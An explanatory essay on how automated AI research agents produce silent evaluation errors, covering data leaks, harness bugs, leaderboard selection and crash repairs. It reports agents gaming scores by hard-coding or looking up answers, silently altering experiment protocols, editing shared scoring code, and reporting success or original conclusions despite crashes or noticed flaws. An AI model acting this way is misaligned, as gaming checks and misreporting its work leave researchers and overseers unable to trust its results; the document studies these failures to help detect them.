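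Some recording errors happen even later, when a language model writes up the results. *ScientistOne* (2026) audited papers written by several automated research systems and reran the submitted code. One paper reported a headline score of 12.74, but its code produced 26.24. Another relabelled a cost, which should be low, as a "utility", which should be high, so a result worse than the baseline read as an improvement. Checking the evaluation code would not have revealed either mistake, because both were in the text.

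### Good methods with bad scores

Most of these errors make a model look better than it is. A bug in the model's own code usually makes it look worse, and can be just as silent. The TCN (temporal convolutional network) that AlphaLab's Strategist dismissed as "not competitive" may be an example. Its RMSE was 0.050, while repeating the last known value for the next 24 hours gives a lower error, 0.0446. A working TCN with access to recent traffic should learn to do at least that well, so the score probably reflects a bug or poor training settings more than a weakness of TCNs.

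The evaluation may have been correct here. If the code fed the network inputs on the wrong scale, for instance, 0.050 would be an accurate score for a broken program, and the mistake would be reading it as a score for the method. Checking the harness would not reveal the problem.

Published results can provide a rough check on such cases. AlphaLab's version of DeepAR, an established forecasting model, scored 0.0251 on the traffic data, close to the published 0.0249, which suggests the code was sound. The check is rough because tuning and test procedures differ. AlphaLab's version of another model, PatchTST, had an error 27% below the published one. The paper lists no published score for a TCN.

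These errors are probably harder to find than leaks. People tend to look closely at a surprisingly good result because they want to use it or build on it. The system usually abandons an approach after a poor result, as AlphaLab did when it cancelled the remaining TCN experiments.

### Accidents and gaming

A deliberate shortcut may also inflate a score. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to use an error-prone automatic transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone had recited, and to divide the transcript by verse. Each agent did three runs of up to 30 experiments or one hour. The agents could change only their own solution, and they kept a change if it improved the score on 258 recordings. Lower scores were better, and an empty solution scored 2.0.

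Each of Codex's final programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, largely memorised answers to particular recordings, while Claude Code's programs contained none. Judged by average score alone, Codex looked about ten times better, with 0.007 against Claude Code's 0.078. Askarbekuly and colleagues had accidentally left open the loophole of hard-coding answers. They could easily measure its use because verse numbers in this dataset are six-digit numbers, which a simple script can count. In most tasks, memorised answers would be harder to recognise.

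The method with the inflated score was still the better one, but its lead was far smaller than the first study had suggested. In a second study, Askarbekuly and colleagues tested the agents on recordings they had not seen and stopped showing them the expected answers when they failed. The memorised answers disappeared. Codex had the lower average error at identifying and dividing verses, 0.085 compared with 0.121, although it wrongly accepted one recording that wasn't a recitation.

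The agent's intention is often unclear even from the code. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that their system beat the best published result on 11 of 20 research tasks, but when they checked the solutions by hand, only six were clean. On a task about financial questions, the agent got a perfect score by downloading the original dataset, extracting the answers and building a lookup table, which is hard to see as an accident. On a language task, the agent added a public dataset's validation split to its training data, and the benchmark used that same split as its test set. The effect was the same as that of the copied default in Parameter Golf. Using extra public data can be reasonable, though, and the agent may not have known that it was training on the test set.

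In a later talk about AlphaLab, Brendan Rappazzo of Morgan Stanley said that a language model can introduce a score-inflating mistake without malicious intent. Such mistakes are more likely to matter when a campaign selects its results by score. Even if accidental errors lowered scores as often as they raised them, the results with inflated scores would rise to the top of the leaderboard, where they would look much like the work of an agent trying to cheat.

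## How one evaluation error affects later results

An evaluation error can affect later experiments in three ways. An error in the shared harness affects every experiment that uses it. If the error is in a single experiment, the leaderboard may rank that experiment first, and the system then builds on it. The Strategist may also turn the wrong score into a lesson in the playbook, which every Worker reads.

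Hogan and colleagues write that evaluation errors "silently corrupt all downstream results". This fits a bug in the harness, but two of their three examples seem to have begun in individual experiments. The suspected leak in the electricity campaign was in the features of particular models, and only some of the traffic experiments reported smoke-test scores. The third error, a faulty comparison with PyTorch's output, was in the harness and could have affected every experiment, but the Critic caught it before the campaign began. The other two errors could affect other experiments only because AlphaLab ranks results and learns from them.

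### Visibility and scope

The labels "self-healing" and "silent corruption" combine two separate properties of a failure: whether the system can detect it, and how many experiments it affects. All four combinations occur:

| | Affects one experiment | Affects all later experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | A model that reads 672 hours of history runs out of GPU memory | An indentation error in the shared harness stops every run at launch |
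| Silent | One model's features include the value it has to predict | The shared harness calculates the metric wrongly |

A visible failure can do more damage than a silent one. The indentation error stopped experiments 43 to 50 of GPT-5.2's language-model campaign, while a leak may do no harm if the affected model still ranks near the bottom.

A silent evaluation error in one experiment affects others as soon as a Worker copies the experiment's code or the Strategist acts on its score. A crash is less likely to spread this way because it produces no score.

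Some errors affect many experiments even when the experiments share no code. GPT-5.1-mini's failed conversion to bits per byte was probably in code that its Workers wrote separately, yet it ruined all 33 experiments. The same language model writes every experiment in a campaign, so it can make the same mistake each time.

### Mistakes in the harness

The damage from a harness bug depends largely on whether it changes how the models rank. Suppose the harness adds up the squared errors correctly but divides the sum by half the number of forecasts. Every RMSE is then √2 (about 1.41) times its true value, so the ratios between the models' RMSEs stay the same and the models rank in the same order.

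A search that used these scores would still choose the right model. As with the missing conversion to bits, only comparisons with outside results would be wrong. The same is true of any bug that still gives better models better scores.

A data leak in the harness usually changes the ranking, because some models benefit from it more than others. Suppose two models have true errors of 10 and 11. The leak lowers the first model's error by 5%, to 9.5. The second model is better at memorising, so the leak lowers its error by 20%, to 8.8. The worse model now ranks first, and the system runs its next experiments on similar designs. The scores may keep improving while the models get better only at exploiting the leak.

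Comparing a score with a published result can reveal a bug that doesn't show in the ranking. On the traffic data, a forecast that repeats the value from a week earlier scores 0.0287 in AlphaLab's harness, the same as the published figure. If the harness had inflated every error by 1.41, the two numbers would have differed. But this forecast involves no training, so the match can't rule out a leak into the training data.

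### Selection by leaderboard

Even if errors are rare, the best score in a campaign can easily be a false one. Suppose that each of *N* experiments has a probability *p* of an error that makes its score better than every correct score. A given experiment has no such error with probability 1 − *p*, and all *N* are free of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. In every other case, the winner is false. The probability of a false winner is therefore

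1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

For a campaign of 50 experiments, this gives:

| Probability of such an error per experiment | Average number of false scores | Probability of a false winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 2% | 1 | 64% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92% |

When *p* is 2%, a campaign has one false score on average, but its winner is more likely to be false than correct. A random sample of five experiments has about a 10% chance of including a false score. A check that catches nine in ten of these errors lowers *p* to 0.2%, which reduces the probability of a false winner from 64% to about 10%. If *p* starts at 5%, the same check leaves a 22% probability of a false winner.

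These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured *p* for AlphaLab. The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in every experiment, and that nobody removes a suspicious score. Errors probably cluster in some campaigns, for example because a particular language model keeps making the same mistake. For the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer campaigns have a false winner. If *p* were 4% in half of all campaigns and zero in the rest, about 44% of campaigns would have a false winner, compared with 64% if *p* were 2% in every campaign.

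*N* counts only experiments that produce a score, so crashes reduce the risk of a false winner. If 55% of 50 experiments fail, about 22 remain. At an error rate of 2% per scored experiment, the probability of a false winner then falls from 64% to 36%.

The assumption that an error beats every correct score is plausible late in a campaign, when a small error is enough. The three best models in the Claude Opus 4.6 language-model campaign scored 0.7578, 0.7587 and 0.7624 bits per byte. A bug that improved the third model's score by just over 0.6% would have put it first. So *p* probably rises during a campaign as the leading scores get closer together.

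What happens next depends on how the system uses the ranking. In AIRA2, the search system from Meta whose top-ranked solution once had a false loss of 0.0, agents create new solutions by changing or combining earlier ones. Hambardzumyan and colleagues made highly ranked solutions more likely to serve as parents. With their settings, a solution of rank *r* in a population of *N* has a chance proportional to

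(*N* − *r* + 1)⁵.

In a population of 50, the top solution is the parent about 11% of the time, compared with 2% if the choice were random. If a bug gave it a false score, its offspring may inherit both, because they start from its code. If solutions with the bug filled the top ten places, they would supply about 73% of the parents. Selection depends only on rank, so an error that barely puts a solution first gives it the same advantage as one that gives it a perfect score.

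Hambardzumyan and colleagues also measured how much unreliable scores limit a search. They entered AIRA2 in 30 past machine-learning competitions and calculated the average percentage of entrants it would have beaten. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores, this figure didn't improve between 24 hours (56.8%) and 72 hours (56.3%). With a fixed evaluation whose labels the agents couldn't see, it rose from 71.8% to 76.0% over the same period.

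They mainly blame lucky data splits and false successes, but also saw bugs that gave perfect scores and stopped all further progress. But the new evaluation changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of bugs from the effect of luck.

A false best score can also cause a system to reject real improvements. In a loop that keeps a change only if it improves the score, every later candidate has to beat the false score. AlphaLab has a related weakness because it is set to stop a campaign after 20 experiments in a row without a new best score. If the fifth experiment had an unbeatable false score, the campaign would end after the twenty-fifth. None of the campaigns that Hogan and colleagues report stopped under this rule, because they all ran out of budget first.

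### Noise and bias

Selection also favours scores that are high by luck, even when the evaluation code has no bugs. In a campaign on exchange rates, AlphaLab ranked trading strategies by their Sharpe ratio, which measures average profit relative to how much profits vary. Of 29 valid results, 22 were negative. The best was 4.21, but it was based on only five trades per currency, and AlphaLab's own report on the experiment included a warning against relying on it.

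Testing on more questions reduces this problem. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by topic and solving maths problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the system adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current instructions. When the system used 16 questions to choose between versions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

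This is close to what statistics predicts. Random error shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so 16 times as much data should reduce it to a quarter, or about 3 to 5 points here.

A *bias*, an error that pushes every measurement in the same direction, doesn't shrink this way. Suppose each measured score is the true value plus a bias *b* and random noise with standard deviation *σ*. The average of *m* independent measurements then differs from the true value by *b*, plus noise with standard deviation

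*σ* / √*m*.

As *m* grows, the noise disappears and *b* stays the same.

Hogan and colleagues ran GPT-5.2's experiments on the language-model task five times with the same harness. The best scores averaged 0.994 bits per byte, with a standard deviation of 0.025, so the standard error of the average is about 0.011. If the harness had left out the conversion from nats to bits, the average would have been 0.689 and the standard error 0.008. The five scores would still have been close together, and more runs would have made the average more precise without correcting the error.

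Repeating an experiment helps if the error is in that experiment alone and someone writes the code again independently. Rerunning the same code with a different random seed would reproduce an error such as a leaked feature.

### The playbook

AlphaLab calls the Strategist after every five analysed experiments, so a wrong score can soon become advice to every Worker. GPT-5.2's traffic playbook condensed 50 experiments into about 800 words. A playbook entry such as "TCN is not competitive" may not mention the experiment behind it, and it can remain after someone corrects the score.

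Playbook entries that overrate a method are easier to correct than entries that underrate one. The Opus playbook for the language-model task at first recommended deep networks. The Strategist tried more of them, saw poor results in experiments 15 to 20 and reversed the advice. But if an entry wrongly advises against a method, the Strategist stops testing it and gets no results that could reveal the mistake. In the GPU-code task, GPT-5.2's playbook contained a rule to cancel all remaining variants of a technique once it had failed on two similar tasks, so two wrongly recorded failures could have ended work on a good technique.

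The playbook's effect on the final result is unclear. Hogan and colleagues turned it off in one language-model campaign and got a best score of 0.994. They describe this as 2.5% worse than the full system, based on the main run's 0.970. But the five runs with a playbook also averaged 0.994, so the difference could easily be luck. The Strategist still saw the leaderboard and the Workers' reports in that campaign, so a wrong score could still have misled it.

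An agent may not correct an early mistake even when later results are inconsistent. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that had to predict the product of a chemical reaction and then calculate several of its properties. The prediction was faulty, and some of the calculations gave inconsistent results. The agent repeated similar calculations without revising the predicted product, so its final answer was based on the faulty prediction. The example contrasts this agent with one built on a different type of language model, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

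*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 800 runs in which AI agents carried out a research project from the first idea to the final report. In 660 of them (82.5%), the agent identified a critical flaw when reviewing its own work but still reported the original conclusion. An AI judge classified the runs, and Fei and colleagues consider this category less reliable than most of the others. Still, the figure suggests that noticing an error often doesn't stop it from affecting later results, as with the electricity scores that AlphaLab flagged but kept.

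A second agent may not notice the error. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that reviewer agents often see the same evidence as the agent whose work they review, so they check whether the report is consistent and miss earlier mistakes. In AlphaLab, the Worker's report and the leaderboard both take the score from the same results file. If the file is wrong, both show the same wrong score, and the Strategist has no reason to doubt it.

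### Strategic failures

A campaign can also go wrong when every score is correct. Hogan and colleagues consider such strategic failures the hardest to detect and the most damaging. In their main example, the Opus traffic campaign, the best model after about ten experiments was a temporal fusion transformer (TFT), a type of forecasting network, with an RMSE of about 0.0226. PatchTST was just behind at about 0.0227. The playbook described TFT as "the clear winner", and the Strategist used nearly all the remaining experiments on it.

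Fourteen of the campaign's 50 experiments tested ways to improve finished forecasts, such as correcting systematic errors or averaging several models. None meaningfully improved on the best single TFT. According to a later note in the playbook, TFT's remaining errors were almost random, which left little to correct.

The early choice of TFT also shows how a small evaluation error could redirect a campaign. TFT led PatchTST by only about 0.4% when the Strategist was narrowing its search, so a leak that improved PatchTST's score by 1% would have reversed their order.

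It is hard to tell whether settling on TFT so early did any harm. Opus never tried iTransformer, the model type that worked best for GPT-5.2. Hogan and colleagues call iTransformer stronger than TFT, but their tables give it a slightly worse RMSE (0.0220, compared with 0.0214 for TFT). Their claim seems to rest on the unexplained score of 0.01837, which may itself come from an evaluation error. If so, there is no evidence that Opus missed a better model, although it did waste the 14 experiments.

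Hogan and colleagues estimate that about one in five campaigns would benefit from a person redirecting the Strategist. They don't explain how they got this figure. The paper describes about 17 campaigns, including repeats and runs with parts of the system removed, so one in five would be three or four of them.

A false playbook entry could belong to more than one tier, since Hogan and colleagues mention false knowledge in the playbook both as a result of a wrong metric and as a strategic failure. It makes more sense to classify each entry by its cause. If the entry is false because a score was wrong, it is a consequence of an evaluation error, and someone has to correct the score before the Strategist can draw the right conclusion. If the scores were right but the Strategist overgeneralized from them, it is a strategic failure, and more varied experiments could correct it.

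One entry in the Opus language-model playbook may be of the second kind. It stated that Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights during training, was always 5% to 12% worse than the standard algorithm, AdamW. The six direct comparisons behind this entry may all have been accurate, but they were not enough to justify "always". The four best models in the Claude Sonnet 4.6 campaign used a combination of Muon and AdamW. They still scored worse than the best Opus models, so the advice may have been right for the designs Opus was testing.

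The dismissal of TCNs is harder to classify. If a bug in the network caused the poor score, the evaluation was still correct and the dismissal was a strategic failure. But more varied experiments on other models would not have corrected it. Someone would have had to look for a bug in the TCN code, and nothing in the playbook suggested there might be one.

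## How repairing a crash can create a silent error

A repair loop ends when the program finishes and records a score. It does not check whether the repaired program still runs the experiment the Strategist asked for. In AlphaLab's electricity campaign, for example, PyTorch 2.9.1 no longer accepted the *verbose* option of a function that lowers the learning rate when training stops improving. Deleting the option fixes the crash and changes only what the program prints. Deleting the function also fixes the crash, but the model then trains without that adjustment and may score worse. Either way, the exit status is zero and the score goes onto the leaderboard under the same name.

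### Running out of memory

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that runs out of GPU memory on images of 256 × 256 pixels. An agent that only needs the program to finish might shrink the images to 64 × 64. Each image then has a sixteenth as many pixels, and in many image models the memory needed for intermediate results falls by about the same factor. But the smaller images lose fine detail. For example, a blood vessel four pixels wide shrinks to one pixel. If the code also shrinks the test images, the score measures performance on a different task.

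Their system, ABE-Ralph, allows repairs that process fewer images at a time. Suppose the original code bases each update of the model on a batch of 32 images. The repaired code can split the batch into 16 *micro-batches* of two images, which saves about as much memory as shrinking the images, and average the results before updating the model. This is called gradient accumulation. If *g*₁ is the change that the first image calls for, *g*₂ the change for the second, and so on, the update is the same as before:

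(*g*₁ + … + *g*₃₂) / 32 = [(*g*₁ + *g*₂) / 2 + … + (*g*₃₁ + *g*₃₂) / 2] / 16.

The equality doesn't hold for every model. Batch normalisation, a common component of image models, rescales values using the average of the current micro-batch, and an average over two images is much noisier than one over 32. Some training methods also compare each image with the others in its batch, and a micro-batch of two leaves only one other image. Small micro-batches can also slow training. AlphaLab's language-model task had a 20-minute limit, so a slower run would have processed less text and probably scored worse.

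A repair can improve the score and still mislead. The AlphaLab Worker whose model ran out of memory with 672 hours of traffic history used gradient accumulation, but it could have halved the history instead. In GPT-5.2's traffic campaign, the best iTransformer with 336 hours of history had a lower RMSE (0.0220) than the best with 672 hours (0.0229). The two models differed in other ways too, but halving the history might well have improved the score. The leaderboard would then have listed a 336-hour result under a 672-hour model, and the Strategist might have proposed more models with long histories.

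### Shortcuts in 30 reproduced papers

Yu and colleagues looked for such changes in 30 runs in which an AI agent tried to reproduce a well-known machine-learning paper. Each run started from a contract, a file that lists the paper's claims, datasets, comparison methods and metrics, and sets limits on time and computing power. The contract they print, for a paper on document search, allows at most 18 hours on a laptop GPU with 8 gigabytes of memory. Under limits like these, an agent often has to choose between leaving an experiment unfinished and shrinking it.

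The 30 runs appear to be ABE-Ralph's own, not those of the other systems in the comparison, so the results describe an agent that already had written constraints. It achieved an execution rate of 93%, presumably 28 of the 30 runs. Only 13 runs (43%) were free of what Yu and colleagues call "methodological hallucinations". They sort the problems into five categories, and a run can belong to several:

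| Category | Runs | What happened | Is it silent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method integrity collapse | 5 | The agent left out a core part of the method or replaced it with something trivial | Usually |
| Silent protocol degradation | 6 | The agent changed the data, training or settings without permission | Yes |
| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | 4 | The experiment was too small for the method's advantage to appear | The score may be right, but the conclusion is wrong |
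| Quantitative key mismatch | 2 | The agent saved results under the wrong name, such as "acc" for "accuracy" | No, the checking program reports missing results |
| Incomplete execution | 16 | The agent skipped datasets or comparisons | Only if the report claims they were complete |

The run on PEGASUS, a model that summarises text, is the clearest example of a failure leading to a false result. The main idea of PEGASUS is a special form of pretraining, but the pretrained model failed to download, so the agent trained PEGASUS from scratch with three passes over 50,000 examples. This version performed 32% worse than BERT and 55% worse than BART, two other language models, which reversed the original paper's ranking. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that PEGASUS summarises badly, although the run never tested its main idea.

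The run on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is harder to interpret because *Beyond Execution* describes two different faults. In RAG, a system searches for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The main text reports that the answer generator failed to compile and the agent replaced it with a lookup of exactly matching strings, which still produced matching metrics. A lookup table that contains the answers inflates the score. According to the appendix, the generator answered from memory when the search failed, which lowered the score to 1.8% of answers exactly right, compared with 42.1% when the search worked.

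In another run, on the reinforcement-learning method PPO, all nine experiments with simulated robots crashed. The agent still claimed success at this kind of continuous control in its report, based on its results on CartPole, a simpler task in which a program balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. The crashes were easy to detect, and the false claim appeared only in the report.

Not all 17 runs with problems had silent errors. Five had only missing or wrongly named results, which a program can detect by comparing the output with the contract. The U-Net run had missing results and a small-scale comparison that contradicted the paper. The remaining 11 runs fall into the two categories that Yu and colleagues consider most dangerous, but three don't fit well. In the runs on SimCLR and DDIM, the agent never ran the comparison methods. In the run on Improved DDPM, training was unstable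 and the expected improvement didn't appear, which may just be a failed replication. That leaves about eight of 30 runs in which the agent silently tested something else or misreported what it had tested.

Only three of these eight, RAG, PEGASUS and PPO, clearly began with something failing. In the BERT run, for example, the agent chose different language tasks from those in the contract, and the paper mentions no crash that led to this. The study is therefore better evidence that agents change experiments than that repairs are the main reason they do so.

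### Programs that resume with a wrong result

*Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how often a repaired program gives the right result. Its benchmark, HealBench, contains 265 crashes from 18 Python projects, each with a test that passes once the bug is fixed. The program pauses at the crash, and an agent writes code that changes values in memory so the program can continue. AlphaLab's Workers instead edit the source code and start again. HealBench also excludes out-of-memory errors, so its rates may not carry over to machine-learning experiments.

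The best combination, OpenAI's Codex agent with the model GPT-5.6-Terra, resumed 38.11% of the programs (101) and passed the test in 28.68% (76). Tan and colleagues count every pass as a resumed program too, so 25 programs resumed but failed the test. Those 25 are 9% of all the crashes and 25% of the programs that resumed. The second share matters more for a repair loop. In Gu and colleagues' test on prediction pipelines, the corresponding share after a detailed diagnosis was 23%.

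The share ranged from 12% to 56% across the 12 combinations of agent and model. It was highest for Healer, a system designed for this task, when it used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In that combination, 37 of the 66 programs it resumed failed the test. Unlike the other three agents, Healer has no tool for declining a repair. It also has no tool for exploring the project's files, so it is unclear which limitation matters more.

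Keeping the error is sometimes the right choice. Tan and colleagues give the example of a function that expects a pair of numbers but receives a single one. Code that returns the single number lets the program continue but skips a check that the developers wrote on purpose.

A repair that passes its test can also have harmful side effects. In the web browser qutebrowser, two agents handled a damaged cache file by deleting it. The test checked only the error message, so it missed the deletion. In the image library Pillow, an agent can stop an incomplete image from causing an error by turning on an option that accepts such files, but the option also turns off some later integrity checks. In an image experiment, this repair could let damaged files into the training data.

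In the earlier example, 20 of 50 experiments crash, and two repair attempts per crash get about 17 of them running again. If 25% of those repairs are wrong, about four experiments enter the leaderboard with misleading scores, more than the three or so that visibly fail. A third attempt would rescue about two more, but if difficult crashes lead to cruder repairs, the error rate for those would be higher than 25%.

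### Suppressed errors and missing values

The simplest way to stop a crash is to ignore the error. In Python, a *try/except* block catches an error and runs other code instead of stopping the program. In *Towards Agentic Runtime Healing*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested ways of continuing after a crash, mostly on short programs. Logging the error and carrying on gave the correct result in only 4.3% of cases. When GPT-4 wrote code to handle each error, 72.8% of programs continued and 39.6% gave the correct result, so almost half of the programs that continued were wrong. GPT-4 is an old model, but the 4.3% doesn't depend on a model's ability, because no model wrote that repair.

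These figures show what happens when a program suppresses errors, but not how often coding agents write programs that do so. Yu and colleagues don't count suppressed errors separately or report how often agents invent data to replace a missing file. ABE-Ralph includes a step that searches for the real dataset and blocks the agent from creating a synthetic one. Without such a step, a program could train and test a model on numbers from a simple formula and report an excellent score.

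Hogan and colleagues print a prompt that instructs AlphaLab's Workers to wrap the main part of their program in a try/except block and save partial results if it fails. If the program then ends normally, its exit status is zero and the crash looks like a success. Raising the error again after saving the results would prevent this, but the printed prompt doesn't include that instruction.

The same prompt tells Workers to handle missing values, such as those in rolling averages, by dropping the affected rows or filling the gaps with zero. A 168-hour rolling average doesn't exist for the first 167 hours of a series. The traffic data cover about 14,000 hours, so this affects only about 1% of them, and filling those gaps with zero probably does little harm.

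Filling gaps with zero is riskier when the gaps occur elsewhere. In the traffic data, zero means an empty road. Suppose a sensor records 0.06, then nothing, then 0.06 again. The average of the known values is 0.06, but if the code fills the gap with zero, the average falls to 0.04, and the model receives data that wrongly show lighter traffic. If the code first rescales the data to have a mean of zero, the filled value represents average traffic instead. The effect of the repair can therefore depend on whether the code fills the gaps before or after rescaling.

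The harness asserts that there are 6,034 scored forecasts. If a Worker dropped incomplete rows from the test data, the count could fall below that and the program would stop. Filling the gaps with zero would keep the count at 6,034, so the program would finish. A Worker trying to get past the assertion could easily switch from dropping rows to filling them and treat the problem as solved.

### Repairs to the shared harness

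AlphaLab's Workers could change the scoring code as well as their own experiments. One Worker's repair to the scoring code caused the indentation error that stopped experiments 43 to 50 of GPT-5.2's language-model campaign.

With the same access, the Worker could have changed how the harness calculates scores. For example, if an experiment ran out of time during scoring, the Worker might have fixed this by cutting the validation text to a tenth of its length for all experiments. Later experiments would run normally, but the random error in their scores would be about three times as large. The leaderboard would rank experiments 43 to 50 against the first 42 as if the harness had scored them all the same way.

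After the indentation error, the Supervisor added a note telling agents to check that Python can load the affected harness file before they submit a job. This would catch another indentation mistake but not a changed metric, because Python can still load a file whose metric has changed. Denying Workers permission to edit the harness would have prevented both problems. A Worker that found a real bug there would then have to report it to an agent with permission to fix it.

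### Limiting what a repair may change

A system can avoid many of these errors if it lists in advance what a repair may change and records any other change as a new experiment. For example:

| Failure | Allowed repair | New experiment |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs out of memory | Use smaller micro-batches with gradient accumulation | Shrink the images or shorten the history |
| A pretrained model doesn't download | Get the same file from another server | Train from scratch |
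| A library has removed an option | Use an equivalent option | Remove the part of the method that used it |
| Training takes too long | Load the data faster | Train on less data |

The list of allowed repairs has to suit the experiment. Yu and colleagues' contract for the document-search paper allows smaller batches, which are safe for most models but would change this one. The paper's method, dense passage retrieval, trains the model partly by having it tell the right passage apart from the other passages in the batch. A smaller batch gives the model fewer wrong passages to learn from, and ordinary gradient accumulation doesn't restore them.

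Giving the agent the list isn't enough either. In six of the 30 runs, the agent changed the protocol even though it had a contract. One of the main repair steps in ABE-Ralph's published workflow prompts Claude to compare the code with the contract and patch it, so the agent still decides whether its own change is allowed. Yu and colleagues also gave Claude Code, one of the systems they compared, equivalent constraints in its prompt. They found in its logs that it often removed parts of networks or reduced image resolution to get a program to finish, but they don't give a count.

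An ordinary program can enforce part of the list by comparing an experiment's settings before and after a repair, and blocking the score from being recorded under the old name if a protected setting has changed. This would catch a change from 256 to 64 pixels in a settings file, but not a rewritten function that ignores the setting and shrinks the images anyway. Someone therefore also has to review changes to the code.

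Recording the change as a new experiment also keeps the result useful. Training PEGASUS from scratch is a reasonable way to measure how much its pretraining matters, as long as the leaderboard labels it correctly. The original experiment stays on record as failed, so the Strategist can see that the idea is still untested. The Strategist can then decide whether the altered version is worth one of the campaign's 50 experiments, instead of leaving that decision to a Worker that is trying to fix a crash.

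## How often audits find silent errors

AlphaLab records every crash, but Hogan and colleagues could count an evaluation error only if somebody noticed it, so such errors may not be as rare as they judge. If reviewers find a share *d* of the silent errors, the true number is roughly

number found / *d*.

Hogan and colleagues give three examples of evaluation errors. If those were all that reviewers found, and reviewers catch one such error in five, the true number would be about 15 (3 / 0.2). Suppose ten experiments also crashed over the same period. The records would contain more than three times as many crashes as silent errors, even though silent errors were more common. Nobody has measured *d*, the share of silent errors that reviewers catch, for AlphaLab. If it were 60%, the three known errors would imply a total of only five.

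Finding no errors isn't very reassuring. If a campaign has five silent errors and reviewers have a 20% chance of catching each one, they will miss all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 33%).

An audit can find far more silent errors than warning flags do. *BuySideFlow* (2026), a benchmark for investment research, requires agents to use only information that was available on a given date. An audit of 900 submissions found that 538 broke this rule, including 193 of the 380 with a correct final answer. Warning flags had marked only 200 submissions, 188 of them correctly. Those 200 were 23% of the 883 submissions that contained any code, while the audit found violations in 61%.

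### Errors that only one reviewer finds

Even careful reviewers miss errors, and comparing the errors two reviewers find gives a rough idea of how many. Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, gave coding agents the data, code and papers from eight studies of brain activity in mice. The agents had to convert each dataset into a common format, and a supplied program then used the converted data to predict the animals' behaviour or details of their task. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each made three attempts per dataset, and all 48 runs finished and produced usable files.

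Two people then independently rated the same 1,236 decisions in the agents' code against solutions the researchers had written by hand. They counted a decision as a mistake if it was wrong or could reduce data quality. One evaluator flagged 159 decisions and the other 154, but only 95 were flagged by both.

Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. The first evaluator found 95 of the second evaluator's 154 mistakes, or 62%. If the first evaluator also found 62% of all mistakes, the total would be

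159 × 154 / 95 ≈ 258,

or 21% of the decisions. Together the evaluators flagged 218, so about 40 mistakes would have escaped both.

This estimate assumes that the flags are correct and that the evaluators miss errors independently. Both used the same reference solutions, so they may have missed the same errors, which would make the true number higher. But some of their disagreements were probably about what counts as an error, which would make it lower.

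A modest error rate per decision can still spoil most runs. Each run had about 26 rated decisions, and each evaluator counted close to 13% of decisions as wrong. If every decision had a 13% chance of being wrong and mistakes were independent, about 3% of runs would have no mistakes (0.87²⁶). The real share of runs with sound data is probably higher, because mistakes tend to cluster and some of the decisions concerned only the code's efficiency.

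Zhang and Branson also compared the converted data with the reference automatically, on measures such as the number of trials and the accuracy of the predictions. Only 11 of the 48 runs matched on every measure. These checks could make a faulty conversion look good or count a harmless difference as a mismatch. In one run, the agent averaged the recordings over such long intervals that much of the brain activity disappeared, yet the predictions were more accurate than those from the reference data. In others, the mismatch was a time recorded in seconds where the reference used minutes.

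Newer models and better instructions helped. With Opus 5 and a revised prompt, AI judges that had the reference solutions gave the agents' decisions an average score of 91%, though some runs still contained errors.

### Leakage by model and by instruction

In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) withheld the answers for four later years, which let them measure how much silent errors inflated a score. Their agents predicted which futures contracts would do best over roughly the next 20 trading days. The researchers hid the contracts' names and dates so that the language models couldn't use memorized knowledge of markets. The score was a rank correlation, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, and it was typically only about 0.11 to 0.13.

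Four Claude models each did five runs on ten prompts, or 200 runs in total. In 162 of the valid runs, the agent reported a score from its own validation data. In 39 of these (24%), that score was more than 0.2 above the real one. At that gap, a model with a true score of 0.12 would appear to score over 0.32.

Most of these large errors came from the same kind of leak that overlapping forecasting windows cause. The targets for two consecutive days share 19 of their 20 daily returns, so an agent that validates on random days has usually trained on nearly the same targets it is validating on. In 26 of the 28 runs that validated on random days, the agent overstated its score by more than 0.2. In the 115 runs that validated on a separate period, the agent's claimed score was typically 0.009 below the real one, although in three of them Haiku 4.5 claimed far more than it scored.

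Some models made this mistake much more often than others. On seven of the prompts, Sonnet 5.5 chose random days in 18 of 35 runs, Opus 5.5 in 5 and Fable 5.1 in none. Several Opus and Fable agents noticed the problem and kept neighbouring days together. Fable cost about 15 times as much per run as Sonnet, so a team that switches to a cheaper model to afford more experiments may also get more false scores.

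With one prompt, which told the agents to leave a gap between training and validation data, no agent overstated its score by more than 0.049. The overall figure of 24% therefore depends heavily on the mix of models and prompts. It also excludes errors below the threshold. A leak that added 0.05 would not count, although it would raise a true score of 0.12 by about 40%.

Instructions had an even larger effect in Bao, Jiang and colleagues' *LeakBench* (2026), which tested whether agents would use information from the future to predict deaths in hospital. The agents could choose among columns of patient data, including some that hospitals would know only after admission, such as length of stay. *LeakBench* counted a run as leaking if the agent selected any column that wasn't available at the time of prediction.

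In September 2026, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Astra each used leaking columns in all ten runs when asked only for the best possible score. When also told to predict at admission, neither used them in any of ten runs. Whether the first result counts as an error by the agents is debatable, because the first prompt left out when the prediction had to be made. A simple algorithm without a language model, which kept adding whichever column improved the score, also selected the leaking columns every time.

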